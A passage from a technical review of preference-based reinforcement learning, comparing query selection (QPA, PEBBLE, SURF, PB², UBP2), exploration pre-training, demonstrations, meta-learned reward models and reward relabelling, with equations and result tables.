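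### Recent queries and recent practice

The method that Hu and colleagues built on this idea, QPA (short for query-policy alignment), makes three changes to PEBBLE.

QPA limits queries to the agent's latest trajectories, usually the last 10. It chooses pairs from them at random and uses a single reward model, so it needs no uncertainty estimate. The PEBBLE and SURF agents it was compared with chose pairs by disagreement between reward models, from a pool of 100 trajectories. On Walker, each system made 10 queries every 20,000 steps, or about every 20 trajectories. QPA's pool therefore held the newer half of the trajectories since the last round of queries, while the other pool went back five rounds. The larger pool also left out the oldest behaviour, so the experiment compares a shorter recent history with a longer one.

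QPA also changes which stored experience the agent trains on. An off-policy learner normally trains on random samples from its whole replay buffer. With 200 trajectories stored, the last 10 would supply only 5% of these samples. QPA instead draws half of each batch from the recent trajectories and half from the whole buffer, which Hu and colleagues call hybrid experience replay. This gives the Q-function more training in the region that the latest answers cover, while the agent still reuses its old experience. Taking every sample from the whole buffer lowered performance, while raising the recent share from 50% to 80% made little difference. After the last query, QPA returns to sampling at random from the whole buffer.

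QPA cuts each judged pair of 50-step clips into 20 pairs of shorter snippets, each 35 to 45 steps long, and labels every new pair with the original answer. This enlarges the training set without asking more questions, but some of the copied answers may be wrong. If someone rejected a clip because the robot stumbled at the very end, a snippet that leaves out the stumble is still labeled as worse.

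The table gives results at the end of training, averaged over five runs, with a scripted teacher that never made mistakes. The first six rows show returns and the last two show success rates. The "real reward" column is for an agent trained directly on the task's own reward.

| Task | Queries | Real reward | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 60 | 949 | 205 | 544 | 672 |
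| Walker, walking | 100 | 949 | 389 | 611 | 803 |
| Walker, walking | 150 | 949 | 571 | 830 | 862 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 812 | 521 | 462 | 653 |
| Quadruped, running | 1,000 | 660 | 410 | 431 | 496 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 503 | 385 | 333 | 467 |
| Opening a door | 3,000 | 100% | 80% | 50% | 84% |
| Opening a drawer | 3,000 | 92% | 58% | 47% | 65% |

QPA has the highest average of the three preference-based methods in every row. Its advantage is clearest on Walker, where it did better with 60 queries than PEBBLE did with 150. SURF almost caught up at 150 queries, so QPA's lead over it shrinks as the number of answers grows. On the drawer task, each method's success rate had a standard deviation of more than 40 percentage points between runs, so QPA's 7-point lead over PEBBLE is weak evidence. Recent queries also can't make up for a budget that is far too small. With 5,000 queries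 instead of 10,000, QPA scored only 79 on the humanoid task and PEBBLE scored 28.

These figures combine all three changes. Hu and colleagues separately tested adding only the recent queries to PEBBLE on Walker and Cheetah. The queried clips became much more typical of the current policy, and performance improved considerably. When they added the parts of QPA one by one, recent queries helped, but the full gain required combining them with hybrid replay. The snippets helped on most tasks.

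### Does it help to ask about older behaviour as well?

Hu and colleagues tested whether a few questions about older clips could reveal good behaviour that the current policy has missed. They drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the entire replay buffer and the rest from recent trajectories. Both mixtures performed worse than QPA on the walking and running tasks. Hu and colleagues argue that searching old clips finds high-reward behaviour only by chance, while asking about recent behaviour reliably helps the agent make its next improvement.

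QPA still relies on the policy to discover new behaviour, and uses the queries to evaluate that behaviour. Like PEBBLE, it uses soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm that gives the policy a bonus for keeping its actions varied. Performance suffered when the researchers removed this bonus.

The pool of recent trajectories can also be too small. Hu and colleagues tried pools of 5, 10 and 50 trajectories and generally recommend 10. With 50, QPA lost its benefit on the Quadruped running task. A pool of 5 was not always better than a pool of 10, perhaps because clips from so few trajectories look alike and comparing them gives little information.

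All of this fits the explanation that recent queries work because they are relevant to the current policy. But recent clips usually also show better behaviour, since the agent improves during training. A query comparing two decent walks may be useful because the agent is walking now, or because it teaches finer distinctions than a query comparing two falls. Mixing in older clips changes both relevance and quality, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

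### What misalignment does not explain

The 2017 system learned on-policy, and its clips came from the current policy's behaviour. Hu and colleagues say that on-policy methods don't suffer from query-policy misalignment, so misalignment can't be the main reason disagreement sampling did worse than random choice on some of the 2017 tasks. It also doesn't explain why uncertainty sampling helped PEBBLE on Quadruped, where the candidates came from stored experience.

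Poor uncertainty estimates are a more likely cause of the 2017 result. *PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) examined how much the members of a reward-model ensemble differ by training several agents at once, each with its own reward model from the ensemble. If the models had captured different possibilities for what the person wants, the agents should have behaved differently. In a navigation task, the learned rewards were very similar and the agents' paths overlapped heavily. On the walking and running tasks, these agents performed about as well as QPA, which does not try to represent uncertainty. If an ensemble's members are nearly identical, their disagreement may be largely noise, in which case choosing queries by it is close to choosing at random.

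Driss and colleagues also found a case in which choosing queries from the agent's recent behaviour kept it in the wrong region. After four answers in a two-dimensional navigation task, the reward model gave its highest scores to the upper-left region, although the real reward was higher elsewhere. QPA's agent moved to the upper left, so its next queries compared clips from there. After 20 answers it was still stuck. Hu and colleagues' navigation test could not have exposed this problem as easily, because its reward rises steadily towards the goal and small improvements always lead the agent closer to it.

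The average returns in Driss and colleagues' experiments show a similar weakness when answers are very scarce (numbers closer to zero are better):

| Queries in 2D navigation | PEBBLE | QPA | PB² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −324 | −406 | −211 |
| 6 | −156 | −285 | −141 |
| 8 | −196 | −235 | −179 |
| 10 | −165 | −112 | −127 |

QPA trailed PEBBLE with up to 8 queries and overtook it with 10. In a second task, a maze, QPA trailed with 8 and 12 queries and led with 16 and 20. Hu and colleagues argued that local guidance is most useful when feedback is limited, but these results suggest that the first few answers may be too unreliable to justify focusing on one region. The evidence is thin, because each average covers five runs and QPA's returns had a standard deviation of about 160 in the first three rows.

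PB² is designed to avoid the trap by training three agents on the same reward model. One agent only maximises the learned reward. The other two get a bonus for visiting states from which a separate network can identify which agent is acting, provided their return stays within 10% of the first agent's. The person then compares clips from different agents, so the questions cover more varied behaviour that still gets high predicted reward. With a perfectly consistent teacher, PB² and QPA performed similarly on the walking and running tasks, which suggests that the local trap is not a serious problem there.

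### Combining recency with other criteria

Newer methods treat recency as one criterion among several. *DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combines it with uncertainty and diversity. According to LMU Munich's *Excited to share our latest work at hashtag#AAAI2025!* (2025), the method prioritizes queries relevant to the current policy, uses the reward model's uncertainty to pick informative ones, and removes near-duplicates by clustering. This addresses both the irrelevant queries that uncertainty sampling can produce and the similar clips that come from a small recent pool.

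*DAPPER* (2025) makes the clips themselves more distinct. Like PB², it compares clips from different policies. It trains each new policy on a weighted mix of the learned reward and a bonus for being distinguishable from earlier policies.

Another option is to judge relevance by how good a behaviour seems. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) proposes a rule with an adjustable weight α. At α = 1, the rule compares strong candidates with each other to refine the ranking at the top. At α = 0, the exploratory setting, it still includes the current best candidate in every comparison, and pairs it with the candidate whose chance of beating it is most uncertain.

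*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest challenge to asking only about recent behaviour. Its system ranks pairs across the whole replay buffer and prefers those with both high predicted reward and high uncertainty. On ten Meta-World tasks, the full system's success rate, averaged over training, was 76.1%, compared with 69.3% without this selection rule. Faster learning raises this average. The full system scored higher on every task, but more than a third of the average gain came from one task, sweeping an object into a hole, where success rose from 11% to 36%.

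The rule also beat disagreement and entropy sampling on the difficult tasks the researchers chose for that comparison. On door opening, entropy sampling averaged 0.1%, while the full system averaged about 71%. An older clip can be worth asking about, probably because clips with high predicted reward show behaviour that the policy may soon return to. This weakens the case for excluding old experience, but it doesn't support choosing queries by uncertainty alone. Nabail and colleagues did not compare their system with QPA, and their system also plans ahead with a learned model of the environment, so it is unclear which rule would do better in the same agent.

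*LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from teachers with conflicting goals, normally picks queries at random. Choosing the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger brought only a modest gain at the same budget. Clip length mattered much more than which clips the person saw, but longer clips take more time to judge. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame, so a method that needs fewer queries because its clips are longer may save less of the person's time than the query count suggests.

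## What can the agent learn before the first question?

At the start of training, a system has only poor clips to choose from. An untrained policy sends random forces to a robot's joints, so the robot twitches and falls in much the same way each time. A person who wants it to walk has little reason to prefer one fall to another. Lee and colleagues argue that these uninformative early queries are one reason preference-based agents need so many answers before they make progress. Their method, PEBBLE, therefore lets the agent explore on its own before anyone judges its behaviour.

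### Rewarding unfamiliar states

During this phase the agent practises for an intrinsic reward, which it calculates itself without any information about the task. The reward encourages it to visit as wide a range of states as possible. The measure of range is the entropy of the visited states,

H(s) = −E[log p(s)],

where p(s) is the density of the agent's visits around state s. Entropy is low if the agent keeps returning to a few states and high if it spreads its visits evenly over many.

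The agent doesn't know p(s), but it can estimate the density from how crowded the neighbourhood of s is. Suppose it has visited N states, and let d be the distance from s to its k-th nearest neighbour among them. A ball of radius d around s then holds about k of the N states, so the density is roughly k / (N · V), where V is the ball's volume. If a state consists of q numbers, V equals a constant c times d to the power q. Therefore

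−log p(s) ≈ log(N · c · d^q / k) = q · log d + log(N · c / k).

The last term is the same for every state, and q only changes the scale. To raise the entropy, the agent has to raise the average of log d, so PEBBLE uses

intrinsic reward of s = log(distance from s to its k-th nearest neighbour).

Suppose each state is a single number and the agent has visited 0, 1, 2 and 10. With k = 1, the state at 10 is 8 away from its nearest neighbour and earns log 8, or 2.08. The other three states are each 1 away from their nearest neighbour and earn log 1 = 0. The estimated density of visits is 1/8 at state 1 and 1/64 at state 10, so the state that earns more is in the region with one-eighth the density.

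The reward for a state falls as the agent visits others nearby. If the agent next visits 9, that visit earns nothing and the reward at 10 drops to zero, because the two states are only 1 apart. A visit to 6, in the middle of the gap, would earn log 4, or 1.39. The average reward is also higher when the states are evenly spread than when one is far from the rest. It is 1.20 for four states spaced evenly between 0 and 10, but 0.52 for the original four.

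PEBBLE measures the distances against all the states in the replay buffer and divides the intrinsic reward by a running estimate of its standard deviation to keep its scale steady. It trains the policy on this reward with soft actor-critic, the same algorithm it uses after the questions begin, when the learned reward replaces the intrinsic one. Some later methods keep an exploration bonus throughout training.

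### How much the exploration helped

Lee and colleagues let the agent explore for 10,000 steps, which takes little practice and no answers. On the walking and running tasks, this is ten episodes, or half the interval between two rounds of questions. Their learning curves include these steps.

The test of the exploration phase used the Quadruped task, with 1,400 queries and ten runs of each version. Recomputing the stored rewards whenever the reward model changed greatly improved the agent on its own. Adding the exploration phase made the agent learn faster and reach a higher final return. The evidence is a set of learning curves for this one task, without figures for the size of the gain.

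Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement to the more varied clips, which they say lead to a better-shaped reward. Varied clips should also be easier for a person to judge, but this experiment couldn't show this because a scripted teacher can rank two nearly identical falls as easily as a fall and a step. The gain could therefore be larger with real people. The improvement in this experiment could also have come from the agent starting the task with a policy that already moves coherently and a buffer full of varied experience.

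Lee and colleagues also added the same phase to Preference PPO, their version of the 2017 system with a newer on-policy algorithm, and it improved performance on Quadruped and Walker. That algorithm keeps no replay buffer, so stored experience can't explain this gain. Either the first clips were more informative or the policy had a better starting point. Showing a teacher the exploratory clips and then training a policy from scratch would separate these explanations, but they don't report such a test.

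### When varied states are not useful states

The entropy reward treats all differences between states alike. A robot arm that swings 30 centimetres through empty air may move further from its earlier states than one that pulls a drawer open by 2 centimetres. The swing then earns more reward, although only the drawer matters to the person. The distance may also combine positions with speeds, so the choice of units matters, and a limb that flails quickly can look more novel than one that does something new.

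This is probably less of a problem for walking. A robot that tries many body positions will be upright in some of them, and a teacher can start by preferring those. But manipulation tasks have stages, and a teacher who sees only clips of an arm missing a drawer handle, however varied the misses, can give little feedback about pulling it.

In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh found that unsupervised exploration brought no large improvement on Meta-World's manipulation tasks. They suggest that an agent can quickly explore enough of the states that matter in Cheetah or Quadruped, while Meta-World's longer tasks require it to reach and handle particular objects. This is consistent with the results for PEBBLE, whose exploration phase was tested only on walking. The best evidence for entropy-based pre-training therefore comes from tasks in which almost any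 new movement is relevant.

### Starting from demonstrations

When random behavior rarely reaches the interesting states, a person can show the agent how to get there. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, combined comparisons with recordings of an expert game tester. They first trained a policy to imitate the recordings, using a loss that pushes the estimated value of the expert's action above those of all other actions by a fixed margin. The first 500 queries compared clips of this policy's play. They fitted a reward model to the answers, trained the policy on the recordings again with predicted rewards attached, and then started the usual loop of acting and asking. The recordings stayed in the replay buffer permanently.

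The benefit depended heavily on the game. On Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where a player must explore for a long time before scoring, agents that learned from comparisons alone made no progress. In most pairs of clips from such games, neither clip contains any points, so the simulated teacher can only label the pair a tie. On Hero, which is also hard to explore, extra labels helped only if the agent also had demonstrations. On Qbert, about 1,100 labels with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 without them. One demonstrated episode was typically enough for a significant improvement.

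Demonstrations made no significant difference on most of the other games. They hurt performance on Enduro because the agent was imitating an expert that averaged 641 points, while agents without demonstrations scored about 1,600. Gradually removing the imitation loss fixed this on Enduro but lowered performance on the games where the agent depended on demonstrations.

Ibarz and colleagues also used the recordings to produce comparison labels without asking a person. They paired every clip in the first queries with a random clip of the expert and automatically labelled the expert's clip as better, which turned 500 labels into 1,500. The extra labels helped on the three games that were hard to explore. They were essential on Private Eye, where ordinary comparisons alone made the imitating agent much worse. They hurt performance on Breakout because the expert had never used the best tactic,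 tunnelling through the wall of bricks and bouncing the ball behind it.

Ibarz and colleagues report that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. This is plausible because the full 6,800 labels would take about nine hours at their assumed rate of 750 an hour, while the recorded demonstrations for each game last between 12 and 84 minutes. However, most of the labels were simulated, and the estimate counts an hour of an expert's play the same as an hour of a contractor's judgements.

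Unlike exploration, this approach requires someone who can perform the task. That is reasonable for a video game with a joystick, but hardly anyone could demonstrate walking by controlling twelve joints of a four-legged robot, even though most people could judge which of two attempts looks better. Lee and colleagues say they use exploration instead because demonstrations are hard to obtain.

### Starting from earlier tasks

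PEBBLE's exploration phase prepares the policy but leaves the reward model untrained. Hejna and Sadigh prepare the reward model instead, using comparisons from earlier tasks to find initial weights that can adapt to a new task after only a few answers. If a robot has already learned to open windows and drawers, for example, its reward models for those tasks should contain much of what it needs for a door, such as the value of bringing the gripper to the handle.

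It relies on a general technique called model-agnostic meta-learning. Let ψ be the initial weights and L(ψ, Dᵢ) the usual cross-entropy loss on the comparisons Dᵢ from earlier task i. One step of ordinary training on that task gives

ψᵢ = ψ − α · ∇L(ψ, Dᵢ),

where ∇L is the slope of the loss and α sets the size of the step. Pre-training then chooses ψ to minimise the sum of L(ψᵢ, Dᵢ) over all the earlier tasks. The loss therefore measures how well the model does after the adaptation step, and ψ itself may be a poor reward model for every single task.

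On a new task, the system returns to ψ each time answers arrive and adapts again using all the answers so far. A version that started from ψ but then trained continuously did worse, though generally still better than PEBBLE with the same number of queries. Hejna and Sadigh pre-trained on ten Meta-World tasks and tested on six others with a scripted teacher. With one twentieth of PEBBLE's original query budget, their method solved almost all of the new tasks nearly every time and performed about as well as PEBBLE with the full budget. At the reduced budget, PEBBLE did not learn a useful policy. After pre-training on ten other running speeds, the agent learned to run at a new speed with about 100 queries, while PEBBLE performed far worse even with 1,000.

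The factor of 20 counts only the answers for the new task. For pre-training, Hejna and Sadigh used 25 variations of each of the ten earlier tasks and 6,000 labelled comparisons for each variation, or 1.5 million in total. A person who took four seconds per comparison would need almost 1,700 hours to answer them. On a task where PEBBLE needs 50,000 answers, the method saves 47,500, so it would take more than 30 such tasks to save as many answers as pre-training used.

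In the experiments, a program generated these labels from the known rewards of the earlier tasks, so no person had to provide them. Hejna and Sadigh point out that policies already trained on the earlier tasks could also supply labels, if a clip from the policy trained for a task is always preferred to a clip from any other policy. The method therefore needs reward functions, trained policies or old answers for related tasks, none of which the exploration phase requires. This makes the method much more suitable for a laboratory that keeps teaching the same robot arm new skills than for one teaching its arm a first skill.

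The earlier tasks also have to resemble the new one. Hejna and Sadigh expect training from scratch to work better when the new task is very different. Even when the tasks are related, pre-training can encourage the wrong behavior. A robot can close a door by slamming its arm into it, but the pre-trained reward model encouraged the arm to grasp the handle first, which probably reduced the method's advantage over PEBBLE in one test.

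### Learning where actions lead

More recent work returns to learning without rewards, but uses far more experience and learns more than just a varied policy. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a goal-independent prediction of how often the agent will visit each state. Earlier visits count more, as in the discounted sum that a Q-function predicts.

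Suppose a robot predicts that if it takes a certain action and then follows a certain policy, it will make 5 discounted visits to the table and 2 to the door. If each visit to the table is worth 1 and each visit to the door 3, the action has a value of 5 · 1 + 2 · 3 = 11. If the person would rather keep the robot away from the table and values those visits at −1, the value is 5 · (−1) + 2 · 3 = 1. The predicted visits are the same in both cases, so the robot can learn to predict them before anyone has expressed a preference.

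A table of visits for every state, action and policy would be impossibly large. Yang and colleagues use an existing method, the forward-backward representation, which trains two networks whose outputs are lists of numbers:

predicted visits to s′ = F(s, a, z) · B(s′).

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. B describes the destination s′. F describes where the agent will go after action a in state s if it follows the policy labelled z. The label z is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, that describes both a goal and the policy trained to achieve it. Once the networks are trained, the value of an action for goal z is F(s, a, z) · z.

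Comparisons then only have to identify z. If the reward of a state is z · B(s), and b_A and b_B are the averages of B over clips A and B, the Bradley-Terry model becomes

P(A preferred to B) = exp(z · b_A) / [exp(z · b_A) + exp(z · b_B)].

As long as B stays fixed, the loss is convex in z, so the search can't get stuck in a poor local solution. Fitting the few hundred numbers in z also takes less data than fitting a whole network. z · B(s) is perhaps more accurately described as a very simple reward model whose inputs were learned without human answers, although Yang and colleagues call this learning without a reward model.

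The best z may lie far from the values used in pre-training, so the full method also fine-tunes F and B on the comparisons. The table gives average returns over four tasks in each environment, with 2,000 comparisons from a scripted teacher. OPRL, an earlier method that trains an ordinary reward model, could choose its own queries from the recorded data.

| Environment | OPRL | Search for z only | With fine-tuning |
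|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 663 | 847 |
| Point mass in a maze | 338 | 69 | 571 |

Yang and colleagues also combined the pre-trained networks with an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. On Cheetah, this version averaged 537, compared with 313 for the best earlier method and 622 for the full method, so pre-training seems to account for most of the improvement there. On Quadruped, it averaged 714, less than half of the way from OPRL to the full method. In a separate Quadruped test with shorter clips, cutting comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered performance by only about 10%.

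These query counts are not comparable with PEBBLE's because the learning here is offline. The agent never acts during training and relies on a fixed set of recorded behaviour and comparisons. The recordings come from an agent that explored without a task reward, and they contain 5 million steps for each environment, 500 times as many as PEBBLE's exploration phase. In the main experiment, the teacher also judged clips of 200 steps, four times as long as PEBBLE's on the same kind of task. Pre-training took about 20 hours of computing, although all the tasks in one environment can share it. Collecting 5 million steps is easy with a simulated robot, but a physical robot might wear out first.

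A preliminary online version, in which the agent collects its own experience, beat an on-policy baseline on the Quadruped tasks. Yang and colleagues did not compare it with PEBBLE, so it is unclear whether the approach reduces the number of answers needed when the agent can also choose its questions.

Even 5 million exploratory steps can miss the states that matter. The maze has four rooms, and the agent always starts in the top left. With fine-tuning, the agent averaged 927 when the goal was in that room but only 6 when it was in the bottom right room, which rarely appears in the recordings. OPRL scored only 53 there.

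## How can old experience be reused when the learned reward changes?

After 200,000 steps of practice, a simulated robot has a long record of what happened when it pushed on its joints. New answers from a person change the learned reward but not the physics. The recorded movements therefore stay accurate while the rewards stored with them go out of date, so PEBBLE keeps the movements and recomputes the rewards.

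### Why stored rewards go wrong

Each entry in a replay buffer contains a state, an action, the next state and a reward. The reward stays valid in ordinary reinforcement learning because it comes from the environment, but in preference-based learning it is the reward model's estimate at the time the entry was stored. Each later update to the model can make that estimate outdated.

On-policy algorithms largely avoid the problem because they never reuse old steps. For this reason, the 2017 system used two of them, TRPO for the robots and A2C for the Atari games. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues describe PPO, a newer on-policy algorithm, as more robust to changing rewards than soft actor-critic.

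Soft actor-critic trains its Q-function by moving each prediction of future reward towards a target:

target = r + γ · V(s′).

Here r is the stored reward, s′ is the next state, V(s′) is the current estimate of the total reward from s′ onward (including a bonus for varied actions), and γ is the discount factor, which is 0.99 in PEBBLE. Suppose the robot made a small hop early in training, and the reward model scored it 0.2. After training on more answers, the model scores the same hop 0.9. If V(s′) is 40, the stored reward gives a target of 0.2 + 39.6 = 39.8, which is 0.7 lower than the 40.5 given by the new reward.

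The error also feeds into the targets of earlier steps, because V is built from the same kind of predictions. If every step is off by 0.7, the errors add up as in Hu and colleagues' error bound:

0.7 / (1 − 0.99) = 70.

PEBBLE's reward model outputs scores between −1 and 1, so total rewards, excluding the bonus for varied actions, lie between −100 and 100. An error of 70 is about a third of that range.

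Errors in the stored rewards do more harm when they are uneven, because they can change which action looks best. An error of the same size everywhere does little harm, since it adds the same amount to the value of every action. Suppose the early reward model gave falls 0.4 and hops 0.2, while the current one gives falls 0.1 and hops 0.9. An agent that trains on the stored rewards will learn to fall. If the buffer holds equal numbers of identical hops from before and after the update, half at 0.2 and half at 0.9, the Q-function will reflect an average reward of 0.55, which neither model predicted.

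A large share of the buffer soon has outdated rewards. On the Walker task, PEBBLE collects human feedback about once every 20,000 steps. Just before the tenth round of feedback, the buffer holds roughly 190,000 steps, and only the last 20,000 have rewards from the current model. Without a correction, almost 90% of a random training batch would have outdated rewards.

### PEBBLE step by step

PEBBLE's user sets how often to hold a feedback session and how many queries to make in each. For a budget of 1,400 queries on Walker or Cheetah, Lee and colleagues used ten sessions of 140. The algorithm runs as follows.

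1. Create a Q-function and a reward model with random weights, and an empty list of answers.
2. Run the exploration phase, which produces a policy and a buffer of 10,000 steps.
3. Check whether a feedback session is due. If not, go to step 7.
4. Choose pairs of segments from the buffer, ask the teacher about each pair, and add the answers to the list.
5. Train the reward model on random batches from the whole list of answers.
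6. Recompute the reward of every step in the buffer with the new reward model.
7. Act with the current policy and store each new step with its predicted reward.
8. Draw random batches from the whole buffer, move the Q-function towards its targets, and adjust the policy towards actions that the Q-function rates highly. Return to step 3.

Step 6 does the relabelling. The first time it runs, it also replaces the exploration rewards, so the agent can learn the person's task from the 10,000 exploratory steps. *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (2022) uses the same step for a robot that moves among people, recomputing all the stored rewards each time it fits a new reward model.

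### The cost and limits of relabelling

Relabelling requires computation but no human time or new interaction with the environment. Over the ten sessions on Walker, the buffer grows from about 10,000 steps to 190,000, so the reward model scores about a million steps in total. The agent processes that many in 1,000 training batches, and scoring a step takes less computation than training on it. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of sessions, because each session covers a longer history. The largest budget in the PEBBLE experiments, 50,000 queries, required about 390 sessions, 4,800 steps apart. If the buffer kept every step, relabelling would mean scoring about 370 million steps in total.

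Relabelling makes the stored rewards agree with the newest reward model, whether or not that model is right. If the model overrates falls, relabelling will give every fall in the buffer too high a reward. Yang and colleagues show how large a reward model's errors can be when answers are scarce. On two Walker tasks, running and flipping, rewards learned from comparisons bunched around the middle of the range and missed much of the structure of the real reward. An agent that used the learned rewards to identify its goal earned substantially less than one that used the real rewards.

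The Q-function also needs time to catch up. Suppose the rewards of all steps rise from 0.2 to 0.9, so that the correct value of every state rises from 20 to 90. Immediately after relabelling, the target is

0.9 + 0.99 · 20 = 20.7,

because V still reflects the old rewards. Relabelling has corrected the reward of one step, and the rest of the correction has to work its way back through repeated training. Soft actor-critic deliberately slows this down to keep learning stable. It calculates V from a delayed copy of the Q-function, which in PEBBLE moves 0.5% of the way towards the current version at every second training step. Even if the Q-function fitted each target perfectly, closing half the gap between 20 and 90 would take about 28,000 training steps. With one training step per step of practice, the next feedback session on Walker would come first.

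This extreme case is fairly harmless because the ranking of the actions stays the same. If the reward changes for only one action, that action's next targets include the change immediately. The delay matters most when a new answer changes the value of something that happens much later, such as the jump at the end of a run-up.

Even with correct rewards, old steps may show situations the agent no longer encounters. QPA, the method based on recent queries, therefore draws half of each training batch from recent trajectories.

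### How well PEBBLE worked

Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with Preference PPO, their version of the 2017 system, using a scripted teacher and ten runs per task. On Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped, PEBBLE needed 1,400 queries to match soft actor-critic trained on the real reward. Preference PPO performed worse than PPO trained on the real reward, even with up to 2,100 queries.

Comparing each method with its own algorithm trained on the true reward is fairer than comparing raw scores, because soft actor-critic and PPO would perform differently even with a perfect reward. But unlike Preference PPO, PEBBLE explores first, reuses old experience, and chooses queries by entropy instead of disagreement, so the comparison is better evidence for the combination of these changes than for any one of them.

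The separate test of relabelling on Quadruped is more informative about reusing old experience. The agents with and without relabelling both reused stored steps, so the large improvement must come from correcting the outdated rewards. However, the test doesn't include simpler remedies, such as discarding the oldest steps.

On six Meta-World tasks, PEBBLE again matched soft actor-critic with the real reward and beat Preference PPO, which had as many queries or more. The budgets were much larger than for walking:

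| Tasks | Maximum queries for PEBBLE |
|---|---|
| Closing a drawer, opening a window, opening a door, pressing a button | 2,500 to 10,000 |
| Sweeping an object into a hole, opening a drawer | 25,000 to 50,000 |

Segments in these tasks lasted only 10 steps, compared with 50 for walking and running. When Lee and colleagues tested segment length on Quadruped, comparing longer segments worked better than comparing single steps, probably because longer segments show more context. The large Meta-World budgets may therefore be partly due to the short segments.

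### Behaviours taught by people

Lee and colleagues also answered queries themselves to teach behaviours for which the test suite has no reward. With 50 queries, a cart learned to swing a pole around, and a one-legged hopper learned a backflip. With 200 queries, the four-legged robot learned to wave a front leg. They could also choose which leg it waved or which way a robot spun, so the behaviours were not accidents of exploration. Each clip they judged lasted one second, and no behaviour took more than an hour of human time.

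Fifty answers is far fewer than the 900 or so used for the 2017 backflip, but the difference isn't a measured saving because the simulated robots and their training differed, and neither backflip was scored for quality. The teachers had also designed the system, so they would have known what kinds of answers help a reward model.

In another demonstration, on the Walker task, an agent trained on the handwritten reward reached the maximum score by walking on one leg. With 200 human answers, the researchers got the robot to walk on both. A scripted teacher based on the handwritten reward could not have corrected this gait, because that reward did not penalize walking on one leg.

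### Stretching the answers with SURF

Relabelling applies the newest reward model to all the agent's past experience, but the reward model still learns only from clips that someone has judged. *SURF*, by Park, Seo and colleagues, changes only this part of PEBBLE. It creates extra training examples for the reward model in two ways.

One way is to let the reward model answer some questions itself. The system takes pairs of segments that nobody has judged and predicts which the teacher would prefer. If the predicted probability is above a threshold, usually 99%, it treats the prediction as an answer, called a pseudo-label. The loss becomes

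loss = loss on real answers + λ · loss on confident pseudo-labels,

where λ sets the weight of the pseudo-labels and was 1 in the main experiments. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a probability of 99% requires a score gap of log 99, or 4.6. Over a 50-step segment, one clip has to score about 0.09 more per step than the other. A stricter threshold of 99.9% requires about 0.14 more per step. For budgets under 1,000 queries, SURF draws 100 unjudged pairs for every judged one, so a session with 10 real questions adds 1,000 candidates for pseudo-labels.

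The other way is to crop the segments, much as QPA does with its snippets. SURF shows the teacher pairs of 60-step segments, then cuts both segments in a pair to the same random length, between 45 and 55 steps, choosing each starting point separately. A single comparison can produce 1,441 different cropped pairs, although they overlap heavily.

Cropping also helps explain how a model can learn from its own predictions. SURF predicts the label from the full segments but trains on cropped ones. If the model predicts a 99.5% chance that one segment is preferred in the full pair, but only 80% in a cropped version, training pushes the second prediction towards the first. The model learns to score slightly shifted versions of a movement consistently, which it might not have learned from a few human labels.

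On six Meta-World tasks, SURF beat PEBBLE with the same number of queries and matched soft actor-critic trained on the real reward on four. It also improved performance on all three walking and running tasks with 100 or 1,000 queries. On Walker with 100 queries, pseudo-labels and cropping each helped, and using both worked best. The advantage over PEBBLE was largest with 50 or 100 queries. With 200 queries and camera images instead of joint positions as input, SURF performed about as well on Walker as an agent trained on the real reward.

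For the window-opening task, Park and colleagues compare SURF's 400 queries with the 2,500 used in the original PEBBLE experiments. But each SURF query showed the teacher a pair of 60-step clips, while the original PEBBLE queries used 10-step clips. The teacher therefore saw almost as much behaviour with SURF (48,000 steps) as with PEBBLE (50,000 steps). The comparison at equal query budgets is more convincing. With 400 queries each, SURF succeeded almost every time and PEBBLE only about half the time, although SURF's clips were still 20% longer than the 50-step clips PEBBLE used.

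Later results are also mixed. In the QPA experiments, SURF beat PEBBLE on only two of the six tasks.

### When pseudo-labels confirm a mistake

Suppose a person's first few answers favour clips in which the robot leans forward, because those were the clips in which it moved. The reward model may then assign high reward to leaning and predict with 99.5% probability that the person would prefer a forward fall to standing upright. SURF adds this wrong prediction to the training data as a label, which further increases the model's confidence in it.

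A human answer can correct an error that false pseudo-labels have reinforced. When the model is 99.5% confident, each false pseudo-label contributes a gradient of only 0.005 on the score gap, while a contradicting human answer contributes 0.995 in the opposite direction, as much as 199 pseudo-labels. But SURF chooses its queries by ensemble disagreement, so it will probably never ask about a mistake that all the models share.

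Park and colleagues warn that inaccurate pseudo-labels can significantly degrade performance, and their tests on Walker are consistent with this. Lowering the threshold to 95% made the agent worse. Using seven unjudged pairs for every judged one in a training batch, instead of four, made it slightly worse, and they suspect the reward model was overfitting to the unjudged pairs.

They also set the threshold by task, at 99.9% for opening a window, sweeping and Cheetah, and at 99% for the others. With a scripted teacher, researchers can try several thresholds and measure which gives the best return. Someone teaching a new behaviour has no real reward for this check and would have to pick a threshold without it.

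### Borrowing answers from other tasks

Pseudo-labels can come from people's answers about related tasks instead of from the reward model they will train. In *PrefO2O*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generate them this way, using 100 answers for each related task. They keep PEBBLE's off-policy learning but ask no questions about the new task.

The system first learns to represent each pair of clips as a list of numbers that describes how the two clips differ. When the agent practises a new task, the system matches its unjudged pairs with judged pairs from earlier tasks. It tries to preserve the distances between pairs, so that pairs close together in the new task are matched with pairs close together in the old ones. The system then labels each new pair by combining the judgments of the old pairs matched with it.

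Instead of accepting or rejecting labels at a fixed threshold, PrefO2O gives each one a weight:

weight = share of the winning vote · exp(−error / typical error).

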